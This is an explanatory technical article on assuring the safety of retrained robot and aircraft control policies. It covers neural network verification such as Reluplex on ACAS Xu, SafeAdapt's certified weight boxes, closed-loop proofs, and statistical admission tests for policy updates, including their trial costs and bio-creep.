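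The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and Mint reports that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots elsewhere, it refers to a separate standard for service robots, a new edition of which was awaiting final approval in June 2026. The IEEE group found that the existing edition of the service robot standard requires sufficient stability in general terms.

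Retraining will make any stability test harder to apply. The IEEE group notes that a humanoid's balance depends so heavily on its control algorithm that testing every combination of task, robot and surroundings would hardly be practical. With a new policy, a robot may step differently after a push or carry its weight further forward, so the same power cut could make it fall in a different direction. A manufacturer that has tested how its robot falls would have to repeat at least some of those tests after each update, even if the motors, brakes and padding stay the same.

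## Proving a policy safe before it runs: ACAS Xu and SafeAdapt

A manufacturer that repeats its fall tests after every update learns only about the falls it tried. For some neural networks, engineers can prove that the network never gives a particular bad output for any input in a given range, including inputs nobody tested. They can require such a proof before a new policy runs. Much of the early work on these proofs used a system that steers drones away from other aircraft.

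### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu takes in the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The same system supplied the backup planner for the simulated F-16s in the Black-Box Simplex tests.

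The developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for computers certified for aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores every possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

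An engineer can read every entry in a table, but a network also gives outputs for all the points between the entries. An earlier certification effort had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that even these tests could not rule out an error between the tested points, and wrote down ten properties to prove instead.

A provable property gives a range for each input and a condition that the output must meet throughout those ranges. One of the ten describes an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching fast:

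- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2 degrees of directly opposite.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For every input that fits this description, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

### How Reluplex searched for a violation

Reluplex is a program that looks for an input that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

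Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Fixing which neurons are "on" (positive) and which are "off" would reduce the whole network to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard technique unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture, solves such equations quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, too many to check one by one.

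Reluplex avoids trying most on-off combinations by letting its trial values contradict each other temporarily and repairing the contradictions one at a time. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two hidden neurons. One receives the input x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The task is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. One hidden neuron must now supply that 0.5, so its input, x, must also be 0.5. The other neuron then receives −0.5 and outputs zero. The values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a suitable input without trying any on-off combinations.

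Larger networks often need some trial and error. When Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem in two, with that neuron on in one half and off in the other. It also keeps narrowing the range each value can take. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the narrowed ranges often left each of the others with only one possible state.

These are the results for the ten properties:

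| Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
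| Four properties about particular encounters, such as a strong right turn when the intruder is near and coming from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The answers took about ten days of computing, not counting the cases that ran out of time. In a preliminary comparison, Reluplex answered all eight of a set of easier questions in under two minutes each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within four hours each.

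The 35 networks violated the property because the property itself was wrong. These networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues accepted this behaviour. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

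### What verifiers attempt today

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Its successors compete every year in VNN-COMP, a contest for programs that verify neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks are still included, but programs now have at most 116 seconds to answer each question, one of which took Reluplex 50 hours.

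The networks in the contest vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The aircraft settles down from any state in a region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly |
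| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to a simple linear model |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same when one, several or all pixels change |

Entrants tried to verify these networks, but a network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that anybody proved it safe. The properties checked for the large networks are also much narrower. A verifier may show that one photograph keeps its label when its pixels change slightly, but nobody can define every picture that contains a pedestrian as ranges of pixel values. The properties that resemble rules for how a machine should behave are mostly for networks with only a few inputs.

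A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers, which are also the basis of language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than the on-off neurons of ACAS Xu. The team that supplied the vision transformers cut them to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and the shortened networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

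A verifier can be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. In the VNN-COMP competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Every property in one set of problems is false by construction, so a verifier that reports a proof there probably has a bug. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs instead of covering them all, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Engineers who use a verifier to decide whether a policy may run therefore need to know whether its positive answers are guaranteed.

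### Interval bound propagation by hand

Most modern verifiers calculate bounds on what a network can output. The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in the network with a range.

As a made-up example, suppose a robot uses three neurons to decide whether to brake. The input is the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres. Two hidden neurons, A and B, feed the output:

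A = max(0, 1 − d)

B = max(0, d − 0.2)

score = A + B − 0.65

The robot brakes when the score is above zero. Its engineers want to prove that it brakes at every distance between 0.4 and 0.6 m.

Over that range, A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and B between 0.2 and 0.4. (If either range extended below zero, the neuron would cut it off at zero.) The lowest possible score is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05, and the highest is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.65 = 0.35. Since the range of scores includes negative values, the proof fails.

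In fact the robot always brakes. As d increases, A falls by as much as B rises, so the score stays at 0.15. Interval bound propagation fails to show this because it adds the lowest A, which occurs at 0.6 m, to the lowest B, which occurs at 0.4 m, even though no obstacle can be at both distances at once. The method can fail to prove a true claim in this way, but it will not prove a false one.

Splitting the range solves the problem here:

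| Distance | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 m | 0.5–0.6 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 0.5–0.6 m | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Both scores are now above zero throughout, which proves the property for the whole range. The winner of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN, combines this kind of splitting with tighter bounds that account for how neurons depend on the same input. Tighter bounds matter more in deeper networks, because each layer starts from the previous layer's ranges and widens them.

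### Why one changed weight voids the proof

Suppose retraining halves the weight that the output gives to neuron B:

score = A + 0.5·B − 0.65

With a single weight changed, the robot brakes at 0.4 m, where the score is 0.05, but drives on at 0.6 m, where the score is −0.05. It now ignores obstacles that it used to brake for. The old proof doesn't rule this out, because it was calculated with the old weight. A smaller change might have been harmless, but the engineers would have to run the verifier again to find out.

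The same would have happened with the ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues planned to retrain. It was one of the 42 networks for which they had proved both properties about an intruder straight ahead, and correcting its one fault would have voided both proofs for that network. The proofs had taken an average of about 11 and 5 minutes per network, so repeating them would be easy. Verification can therefore work well as a test that a small network must pass after retraining before it runs again, although a property that takes 50 hours to prove would slow engineers down considerably.

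Verifying each version separately is too slow for a policy that changes many times a minute. The proof for such a policy has to cover versions that don't exist yet.

### A certified box of weights

Interval bound propagation also works when the weights vary instead of the input. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses it to find a box of weights around a policy known to be safe, within which every policy is safe. The policy can then learn a new task as long as its weights stay in the box. This is bounded adaptation, and it keeps the weights in the box with the same projection that adaptive controllers use. SafeAdapt adds a way to calculate the limits for a neural network.

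The braking network has four weights: two multiply the distance and two multiply the outputs of A and B. Each has a magnitude of 1. Suppose that each may change by up to 0.05 either way, and that the obstacle is 0.6 m away. A and B then each lie between 0.37 and 0.43. The lowest possible score is 0.95 × (0.37 + 0.37) − 0.65, or about 0.05, so the robot brakes for any weights within these limits. The lowest score is about 0.06 at 0.5 m and 0.07 at 0.4 m. If an update would lower B's weight to 0.5, the limit now holds it at 0.95, and the robot still brakes at all three distances.

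If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the lowest score at 0.6 m is −0.04. That box of weights is too large because the network at one corner doesn't brake.

SafeAdapt builds its box in three stages.

The engineers supply a rule that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to a harmful state. In a grid with holes, for example, stepping right is unsafe on any square with a hole to its right. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the *critical* states, those with at least one unsafe action. A policy counts as safe if its highest-scoring action is safe in every critical state.

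**Scoring safety.** "The highest-scoring action is safe" is either true or false, and an optimiser needs a number that changes smoothly. Anisimov and colleagues convert the network's action scores into probabilities and add up the probabilities of the safe actions. If no critical state has more than M safe actions, the total has to exceed

M/(1 + M)

in every critical state.

An example shows why this is enough. If a state has four actions and three are safe, M is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. If the safe actions have a total probability of 0.78, their average is 0.26, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.26 or more. The unsafe action has the remaining 0.22, so it can't be the most probable. If the safe total were exactly 0.75, all four actions could be tied at 0.25.

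A policy may fall short of the threshold and still be safe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe one, where the safe actions' combined probability must reach two thirds. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the total for the safe actions is only 0.60, but the policy still chooses a safe action because it is the most probable. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises to 0.61, but the policy now chooses the unsafe action. Because raising the total can make a policy unsafe while it remains below the threshold, SafeAdapt enforces the threshold and doesn't simply train the policy to raise the total.

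**Finding the largest box.** Each weight θᵢ gets its own allowance αᵢ, so it may lie anywhere between θᵢ − αᵢ and θᵢ + αᵢ. The optimiser maximises

log α₁ + log α₂ + … + log αₚ,

where p is the number of weights, while interval bound propagation checks that the lowest safety score anywhere in the box stays above the threshold. Maximising this sum maximises the volume of the box. The logarithm also stops the optimiser from freezing any weight completely, because log α falls without limit as α approaches zero.

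Training on the new task can then use any method that changes the weights in small steps. After each step, SafeAdapt clips any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. By the theorem, every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state of the old task. The policy is therefore safe on the old task after every update, wherever the machine starts, without a monitor to correct its actions.

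### Ten runs on a frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. It first learned one arrangement of holes and then a different one. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the new task, and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

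| Method | Critical states safe, old task | Episodes safe, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The percentages for episodes correspond to one, six and ten safe runs out of ten. After fine-tuning, the policy still chose correctly in 88% of the critical states, yet nine of the ten runs ended in a hole, because one wrong choice on the agent's route is enough to cause a fall. An admission test that reported only the share of states where a policy is safe could make a very dangerous policy look acceptable.

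SafeAdapt's perfect safety record follows from the theorem, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The last column is more informative because it shows that a policy inside the box could learn something new on this small lake, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Elastic weight consolidation fails because a large enough reward can outweigh its penalty. Training moves a weight away from its old value until the pull of the new reward, g, balances the penalty. With λ as the penalty's strength and F as the estimate of how much the weight mattered, this happens at a distance of

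g/(λF).

Anisimov and colleagues set λ to 5,000. If F is 0.001, a pull of 0.5 moves the weight by 0.1, and a pull of 5 moves it by 1. A box with an allowance of 0.05 limits the movement to 0.05 in both cases.

The estimate F may also be a weakness. The team calculated it from states the agent encountered while training on the old task, so a weight that matters only beside a hole the agent rarely approached may look unimportant and get little protection.

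The results were closer in Poisoned Apple, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. Fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation each left the policy safe in 93% of critical states, but every test episode on the old task was safe because the agent never reached the other 7%. SafeAdapt's guarantee would matter here if the agent started somewhere else. SafeAdapt learned the new task as well as fine-tuning did. It kept the policy safe on the old task, but the reward there fell by about half, from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after fine-tuning.

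Anisimov and colleagues also tried larger lakes. SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task at every size. On the new task it always succeeded on four-by-four and six-by-six grids, but only 88% of the time on eight-by-eight, where both other methods always succeeded. That figure matches seven runs out of eight, although the paper describes ten seeds. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that the box may become too restrictive as the task grows, particularly because the team used the same network for every lake.

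### What the certificate leaves out

SafeAdapt checks every critical state separately, so the number of states has to be finite and manageable. A four-by-four lake has 16 squares, but a robot with ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has 10²⁰ states, which is too many to list.

The proof could instead let the inputs and the weights vary at the same time, but the ranges then widen quickly. In the braking example, each of the three distances passed on its own with an allowance of 0.05. If the distance may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 m, the lowest score falls to −0.13 and the proof fails. Splitting the distance into small pieces would make the proof work in this example, but with many inputs the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

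The theorem relies on the engineers' rule for marking unsafe actions, which checks only one step ahead. This works in a grid, where the agent can stop on any square. But a robot driving towards a wall can reach a point where a crash is unavoidable well before it touches anything, and a rule that checks only for contact at the next step would still mark all its actions as safe. For a moving machine, the rule has to treat every state outside the recoverable set (the states from which the machine can still avoid harm) as harmful, so someone has to calculate that set first.

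SafeAdapt certifies safety only for the old task. On the new lake, the agent may fall into holes while it learns where they are, and the finished policy isn't guaranteed to avoid them all. The engineers could list the new dangers too, but the method needs a safe policy at the centre of the box, and there usually isn't one for the new task before training. SafeAdapt therefore best suits a machine that must keep its old safety rules while it learns to do something else, such as a robot arm that learns to open a new kind of drawer but must still stop when someone reaches in.

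In Frozen Lake, but not in Poisoned Apple, the network's input also includes a label for which of the two tasks it is doing. The label makes it easier to learn new behaviour without disturbing the old, but a robot in service may not have one.

**Random actions.** The guarantee applies when the policy always takes its highest-scoring action. Many learning algorithms, including the one in these experiments, explore by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. With a threshold of 0.75, a robot that explored this way on the old task could take an unsafe action nearly one time in four, even though its weights never left the box.

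**The box may exclude the best policy for the new task**, and no amount of training will then find it. This is partly because a box centred on the old weights can't include a safe policy elsewhere without including everything in between. The cautious bounds shrink the box further, especially for deep networks. Anisimov and colleagues suggest tighter bounds, such as those in α,β-CROWN, though these require more computing.

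A monitor that blocks unsafe actions would avoid several of these problems because it doesn't restrict the weights. Anisimov and colleagues object that such a monitor can hide that a policy has forgotten how to be safe. But a monitor that hides this fault also keeps it from causing harm, and it can protect the machine on the new task too. Engineers could use both, with the box to preserve old behaviour and the monitor to guard against dangers the box doesn't cover.

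### A safe network in an unsafe machine

The proofs described so far cover only a network's outputs. A machine also has sensors, motors and a body that takes time to respond, so it can crash even when its network satisfies the proven property.

A network that satisfies the ACAS Xu property about an approaching intruder may still not prevent a collision. At the speeds the property specifies, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in at most 0.93 seconds. If the network outputs a strong turn and the drone immediately starts turning at 3 degrees per second, it moves about 22 feet sideways before they meet. That may not be enough to miss if the aircraft are at the same height and exactly head-on. The network has to give its warning much earlier, which the property doesn't require. A weak turn or a turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy the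 property.

Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. They suggested doing this by combining their method with an existing analysis of how the aircraft move.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for proofs of this kind. They note that most research still verifies networks in isolation. To verify a whole control loop, a program starts with a range of states and calculates the range of commands the network could give. It puts those commands into the machine's equations of motion to find the range of states that could follow, then repeats both steps for the next decision.

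One of the 12 problems is an adaptive cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the proof has to cover five seconds, so the program repeats the loop 50 times. Any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next round. If each round made the range just 5% too wide, the final range would be more than 11 times too wide. The five-second limit keeps this error manageable, but the car in front is still moving at the end, and the proof doesn't cover what happens if it goes on braking to a standstill.

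Another problem uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the system could have given last, have to keep two aircraft from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The proof also has to account for the pilot, who may choose any of three vertical accelerations after "clear of conflict". Because the system gives new advice every second, ten seconds of "clear of conflict" allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of accelerations.

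These proofs come much closer to showing that the machine is safe, but they cover only small networks for short periods, and they assume that the equations of motion are right. Jäger's delivery robot strayed 11 m from its path even though its look-ahead was sufficient according to its equations. A proof about the whole loop also depends on the network's weights, so retraining invalidates it, just as it does a proof about the network alone. When the network is too large or the machine too complicated to verify again, engineers have to judge the new version by running trials.

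## Testing an update on trials: how much evidence is enough

Trials take time, and a bad policy can cause damage during them. Engineers usually have records from running the old policy, which they can use to estimate how a new policy would perform before they run it.

### Judging a new policy by the old one's records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a test for deciding whether to adopt a new policy. The user chooses a threshold, such as the old policy's average total reward per run, and an acceptable chance of error δ, such as 5%. The algorithm uses recorded runs to estimate the new policy's average total reward and to calculate a lower bound on it with confidence 1 − δ. The new policy replaces the old one only if this bound reaches the threshold.

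The estimate works by reweighting the old runs. The old policy must have chosen its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. For each run, the algorithm divides the new policy's probability of each action by the old policy's, and multiplies these ratios together:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and T is the number of decisions in the run. The algorithm multiplies each run's return by w and averages the results, so runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce count for more.

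The algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to find one candidate policy and the rest only to test it. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same runs, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one could reach 10%.

Thomas and colleagues tried several ways of calculating the bound. The strictest makes no false assumptions about how the returns vary. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, it produced an improved policy from 900 recorded runs, but with 50 runs it never changed the policy. A looser method based on resampling the data could approve improvements after as few as 50 runs, but its real error rate can exceed δ. In the experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, under the permitted 5%. One of the three test problems used real data from online advertising, where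 a bad policy costs money but doesn't injure anyone.

### Why the estimate weakens as the policies diverge

As a made-up example, suppose a robot's old policy turns left or right with equal probability at each of ten junctions, and the new one prefers left. A recorded run that went left every time gets a large weight, and most other runs get a small one. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of runs by their average squared weight to find how many ordinary trials they are worth:

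| New policy's chance of turning left | Weight of an all-left run | What 1,000 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 676 trials |
| 0.7 | 29 | 227 trials |
| 0.9 | 357 | 7 trials |

Longer runs make this worse because every decision adds another ratio to the product. With 100 junctions instead of ten, even the mildest change in the table leaves the 1,000 runs worth only about 20 trials. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds.

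With the strict bound, the method refuses an update when the evidence is weak. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, the method underestimates its return, which also makes refusal more likely. To keep candidates where the evidence is good, Thomas and colleagues can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy picks an action 40% of the time and the mixture is half old and half new, the mixture picks it between 20% and 70% of the time. This restriction reduced the number of runs on Mountain Car from 900 to 400.

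Other researchers have found the approach hard to use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, cites a benchmark in which no method of estimating returns from old data was reliable across all tasks, although estimates improved when the new policy was similar to the one that produced the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared a rival method with high-confidence improvement at δ values of up to 1. A δ of 0.9 gives only 10% confidence and a δ of 1 gives none, so the use of such high values suggests that too few updates passed the test at ordinary settings.

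The guarantee also covers only average return in a world that doesn't change. A delivery policy that saves a minute on every trip but knocks someone over once in 10,000 trips could have a higher average return than the old policy, unless the reward penalizes injuries heavily enough.

### Why one test needs 4,229 pairs and another needs 117

Fresh trials of the new policy avoid the reweighting problem, but they can be so expensive that no update ever passes. Ma and Wu (2026) examined this danger in *When Validation Stops Learning* for robots that learn one task after another. Their admission test requires a new policy to improve on the current task by at least 5 percentage points and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier task.

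Engineers choose one candidate policy, then run it and an older policy from matching starting conditions. Each pair of runs scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the older policy does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average score estimates the change in success rate. The candidate passes if the lower confidence bound on that change is above the required level in every comparison.

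Suppose there are three comparisons, one for the new task and two for old ones. Ma and Wu allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad update and assign 3.04% of it to the first attempt. A common bound, due to Hoeffding, uses only the range of possible scores, here from −1 to +1. Its margin of error for n pairs is

r = √(2·ln(2m/α)/n),

where m is the number of comparisons and α is the chance of error for this attempt. With m = 3 and α = 0.0304, the logarithm is about 5.285. Even if the two policies agree in every pair on an old task, the test can't rule out a 5-point loss until r falls to 0.05:

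n ≥ 2 × 5.285/0.05², or 4,229 pairs.

Three comparisons with two runs per pair take 25,374 runs. The number is so large because the formula gives the same margin whether the policies never disagree or disagree half the time.

The alternative is to count disagreements. If the new policy really lost in 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no loss in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. Ma and Wu use separate upper and lower bounds for gains and for losses, so each of the three comparisons has four bounds, and each bound gets a twelfth of α, or 0.00253. The test therefore needs

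0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.00253, or n ≥ 117.

The three comparisons need 702 runs in total, although proving the gain on the new task may take more. If one pair in a comparison is a loss and no gains offset it, that comparison needs 161 pairs instead of 117.

*Physical AI* describes an automated test station where a robot arm completes about 850 drawer-opening trials a day with three human interventions. At that rate, 702 trials take less than a day and 25,374 take a month.

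Both numbers apply only if the old skill hasn't changed. If the new policy gained in 5% of pairs and lost in another 5%, its success rate would be the same as before, but the counting test would need roughly 600 pairs to show that.

### The pushing experiment

Ma and Wu tried the tests in a simulation where a robot has to push an object a given distance. Each trial is a single push, and it succeeds if the object stops within 0.06 units of the target. The object slides more easily in some of the ten tasks than in others. The robot starts with two tasks and learns the other eight in turn, with up to 2,000 test runs for each update. These are the results over 32 random seeds:

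| Method | Updates adopted | Adopted updates with a violation | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, no test | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Replay old examples too, no test | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Range-based test | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |
| Test that counts disagreements | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

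An opportunity counts as missed if at least one of the four candidate policies met all the requirements but the robot adopted none that did. Under the range-based test, the robot never adopted a policy that failed the requirements, but the test was useless because the robot never learned anything.

A violation was any failure to meet the requirements, including too small a gain on the new task. All 15 of replay's violations were gains that were too small, and replay never broke the limit on losing old skills. Training on the new task alone broke that limit in 251 of 256 updates and left the robot worse off than if it had never learned.

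The trial budget explains most of the missed opportunities. Each adopted update adds a task to protect, so the same 2,000 trials have to cover more comparisons. By the fourth update there are six comparisons, which leaves 166 pairs of trials for each, but Ma and Wu's formula requires 185 even for an unchanged skill. A robot that adopted its first three updates could therefore adopt no more. Across 32 runs of the experiment, the robots could adopt at most 96 updates, and they adopted 95. In a related experiment with a budget of 20,000 trials, the counting test approved 229 of 256 updates, while the range-based test still approved none.

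Replay's perfect result does not show that a robot can do without a test, because its memory could hold every demonstration from all ten tasks, and the tasks were simple enough for one policy to master them all. The simulation was also easy for the counting test, because one of the four candidates changed only a number belonging to the new task and so left the old behaviour unchanged. In a large neural network that shares its weights between tasks, almost any update may alter old behaviour slightly and cause disagreements.

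A single push also leaves out most of what makes robots hard to test. The simulation has no cameras, inertia or contact shapes, and a small error can't grow over a sequence of actions. Ma and Wu present the experiment as a check on the tests themselves. They propose moving on to LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and then to physical robots.

### Dividing one chance of error among many updates

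A 5% chance of error per update adds up over a machine's life. In their paper, Thomas and colleagues put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k updates at no more than 2δ for any k, where δ is the allowed chance of error per update. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 64%, but the tests share data, and Thomas left open whether that lower figure holds.

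Ma and Wu avoid this by giving attempt number t a chance of error of

α_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The first attempt gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the eighth 0.05%. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total never exceeds δ, however many updates follow. The number of pairs needed grows slowly with each attempt. With three comparisons, it rises from 117 for an unchanged skill to 198 at the eighth attempt and 297 at the hundredth. Adding tasks increases the number of runs more, because each task needs its own pairs. At the eighth attempt with ten comparisons, the counting test needs 4,440 runs and the range-based test 170,380.

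Failed attempts also count against the budget. Otherwise, engineers could keep retrying until an update passed, and a bad policy would eventually get through by luck. A bad action can get through the same way when a language model keeps proposing single actions until a check accepts one. Stopping a batch of trials as soon as the results look good has a similar effect, so Ma and Wu fix the number of trials beforehand.

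Other tests account for early stopping in their calculations. *Physical AI* reports one that needed up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which can carry more information than success or failure. Reducing the number of trials matters because an ordinary comparison needs about 356 trials of each policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one with the usual reliability.

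### When engineers reuse the same test

Reusing a fixed set of test situations takes less work than creating a new set for every update. But once engineers know which situations the machine failed in, they may improve the next version only in those situations. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can easily happen even to careful analysts, and describes an algorithm that lets people reuse test data safely.

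A fresh set for each version also solves the problem, at a price. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), T successive versions need a total of

T·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²)

test cases to measure each version's performance to within ε. With ε and δ both at 0.05, one version needs 738 cases and ten versions need 11,983.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, propose telling developers only whether a version passed. Their method is meant for medical software, where test data are scarce. Over ten tests, a developer who gets only yes-or-no answers can arrive at no more than 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different versions, so dividing the allowed chance of error by 1,023 covers every path the developer might take. This makes the test so strict that many good updates fail.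 Feng and colleagues make it less strict by passing an approved version's share of the allowed chance of error on to later tests, and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions.

Reusing a test set may do less harm in practice than in theory. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores generally fell when researchers built new versions of two heavily used image-recognition tests. But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, with little or no sign of overfitting. Thomas and colleagues deliberately reused test runs in their experiments because they expected the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh the small bias, and their error rates stayed low. These results are reassuring for ranking policies, but less so for an admission test with a fixed pass mark, since a general fall in scores can turn a pass into a fail.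 Image tests also contain thousands of pictures, while a robot's test set may contain 50 situations.

Fresh trials don't help if they come from a faulty simulator. In a second experiment, Ma and Wu searched for the best push using a model fitted only to gentle pushes. The model wrongly predicted that pushing twice as hard would move an object twice as far. After 256 tries, the chosen push succeeded about 41 percentage points more often in the model than in the true simulation. The gap was almost the same whether the search reused its test targets or drew new ones each time. When distance was in fact proportional to the strength of the push, the gap was below one point.

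### Comparing an update with the wrong version

A test that allows a small loss in performance must also specify which earlier version to compare against. If engineers compare each update only with the version it replaces, small losses can add up. A robot that succeeds in 90% of trials could lose 4 percentage points with each update, staying within a 5-point limit every time, and succeed in only 50% of trials after ten updates.

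Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, reproduced it in simulated updates to a diagnostic program. Each update made one of two accuracy measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between them, so every two consecutive updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Testing each update against the last approved version regularly let both measures fall well below their starting values.

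Comparing an update with the first version instead has a different flaw, because it can miss the loss of skills learned since then. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill that rises from 30% to 90% and then drops to 26%. The last version passes because it is within 5 points of the first, although the robot has lost nearly everything it learned.

Feng and colleagues require each update to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions, which controlled bio-creep in their simulations. Ma and Wu store one reference policy for each old task and replace it only when the lower confidence bound shows that the new policy is at least as good. In their example, once the 90% policy becomes the reference, any later policy must reach at least 85%. An improvement too small to prove doesn't raise the reference, so later updates can undo it. The pushing experiment is a weak test of this method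 because most tasks reached nearly full success as soon as the robot learned them.

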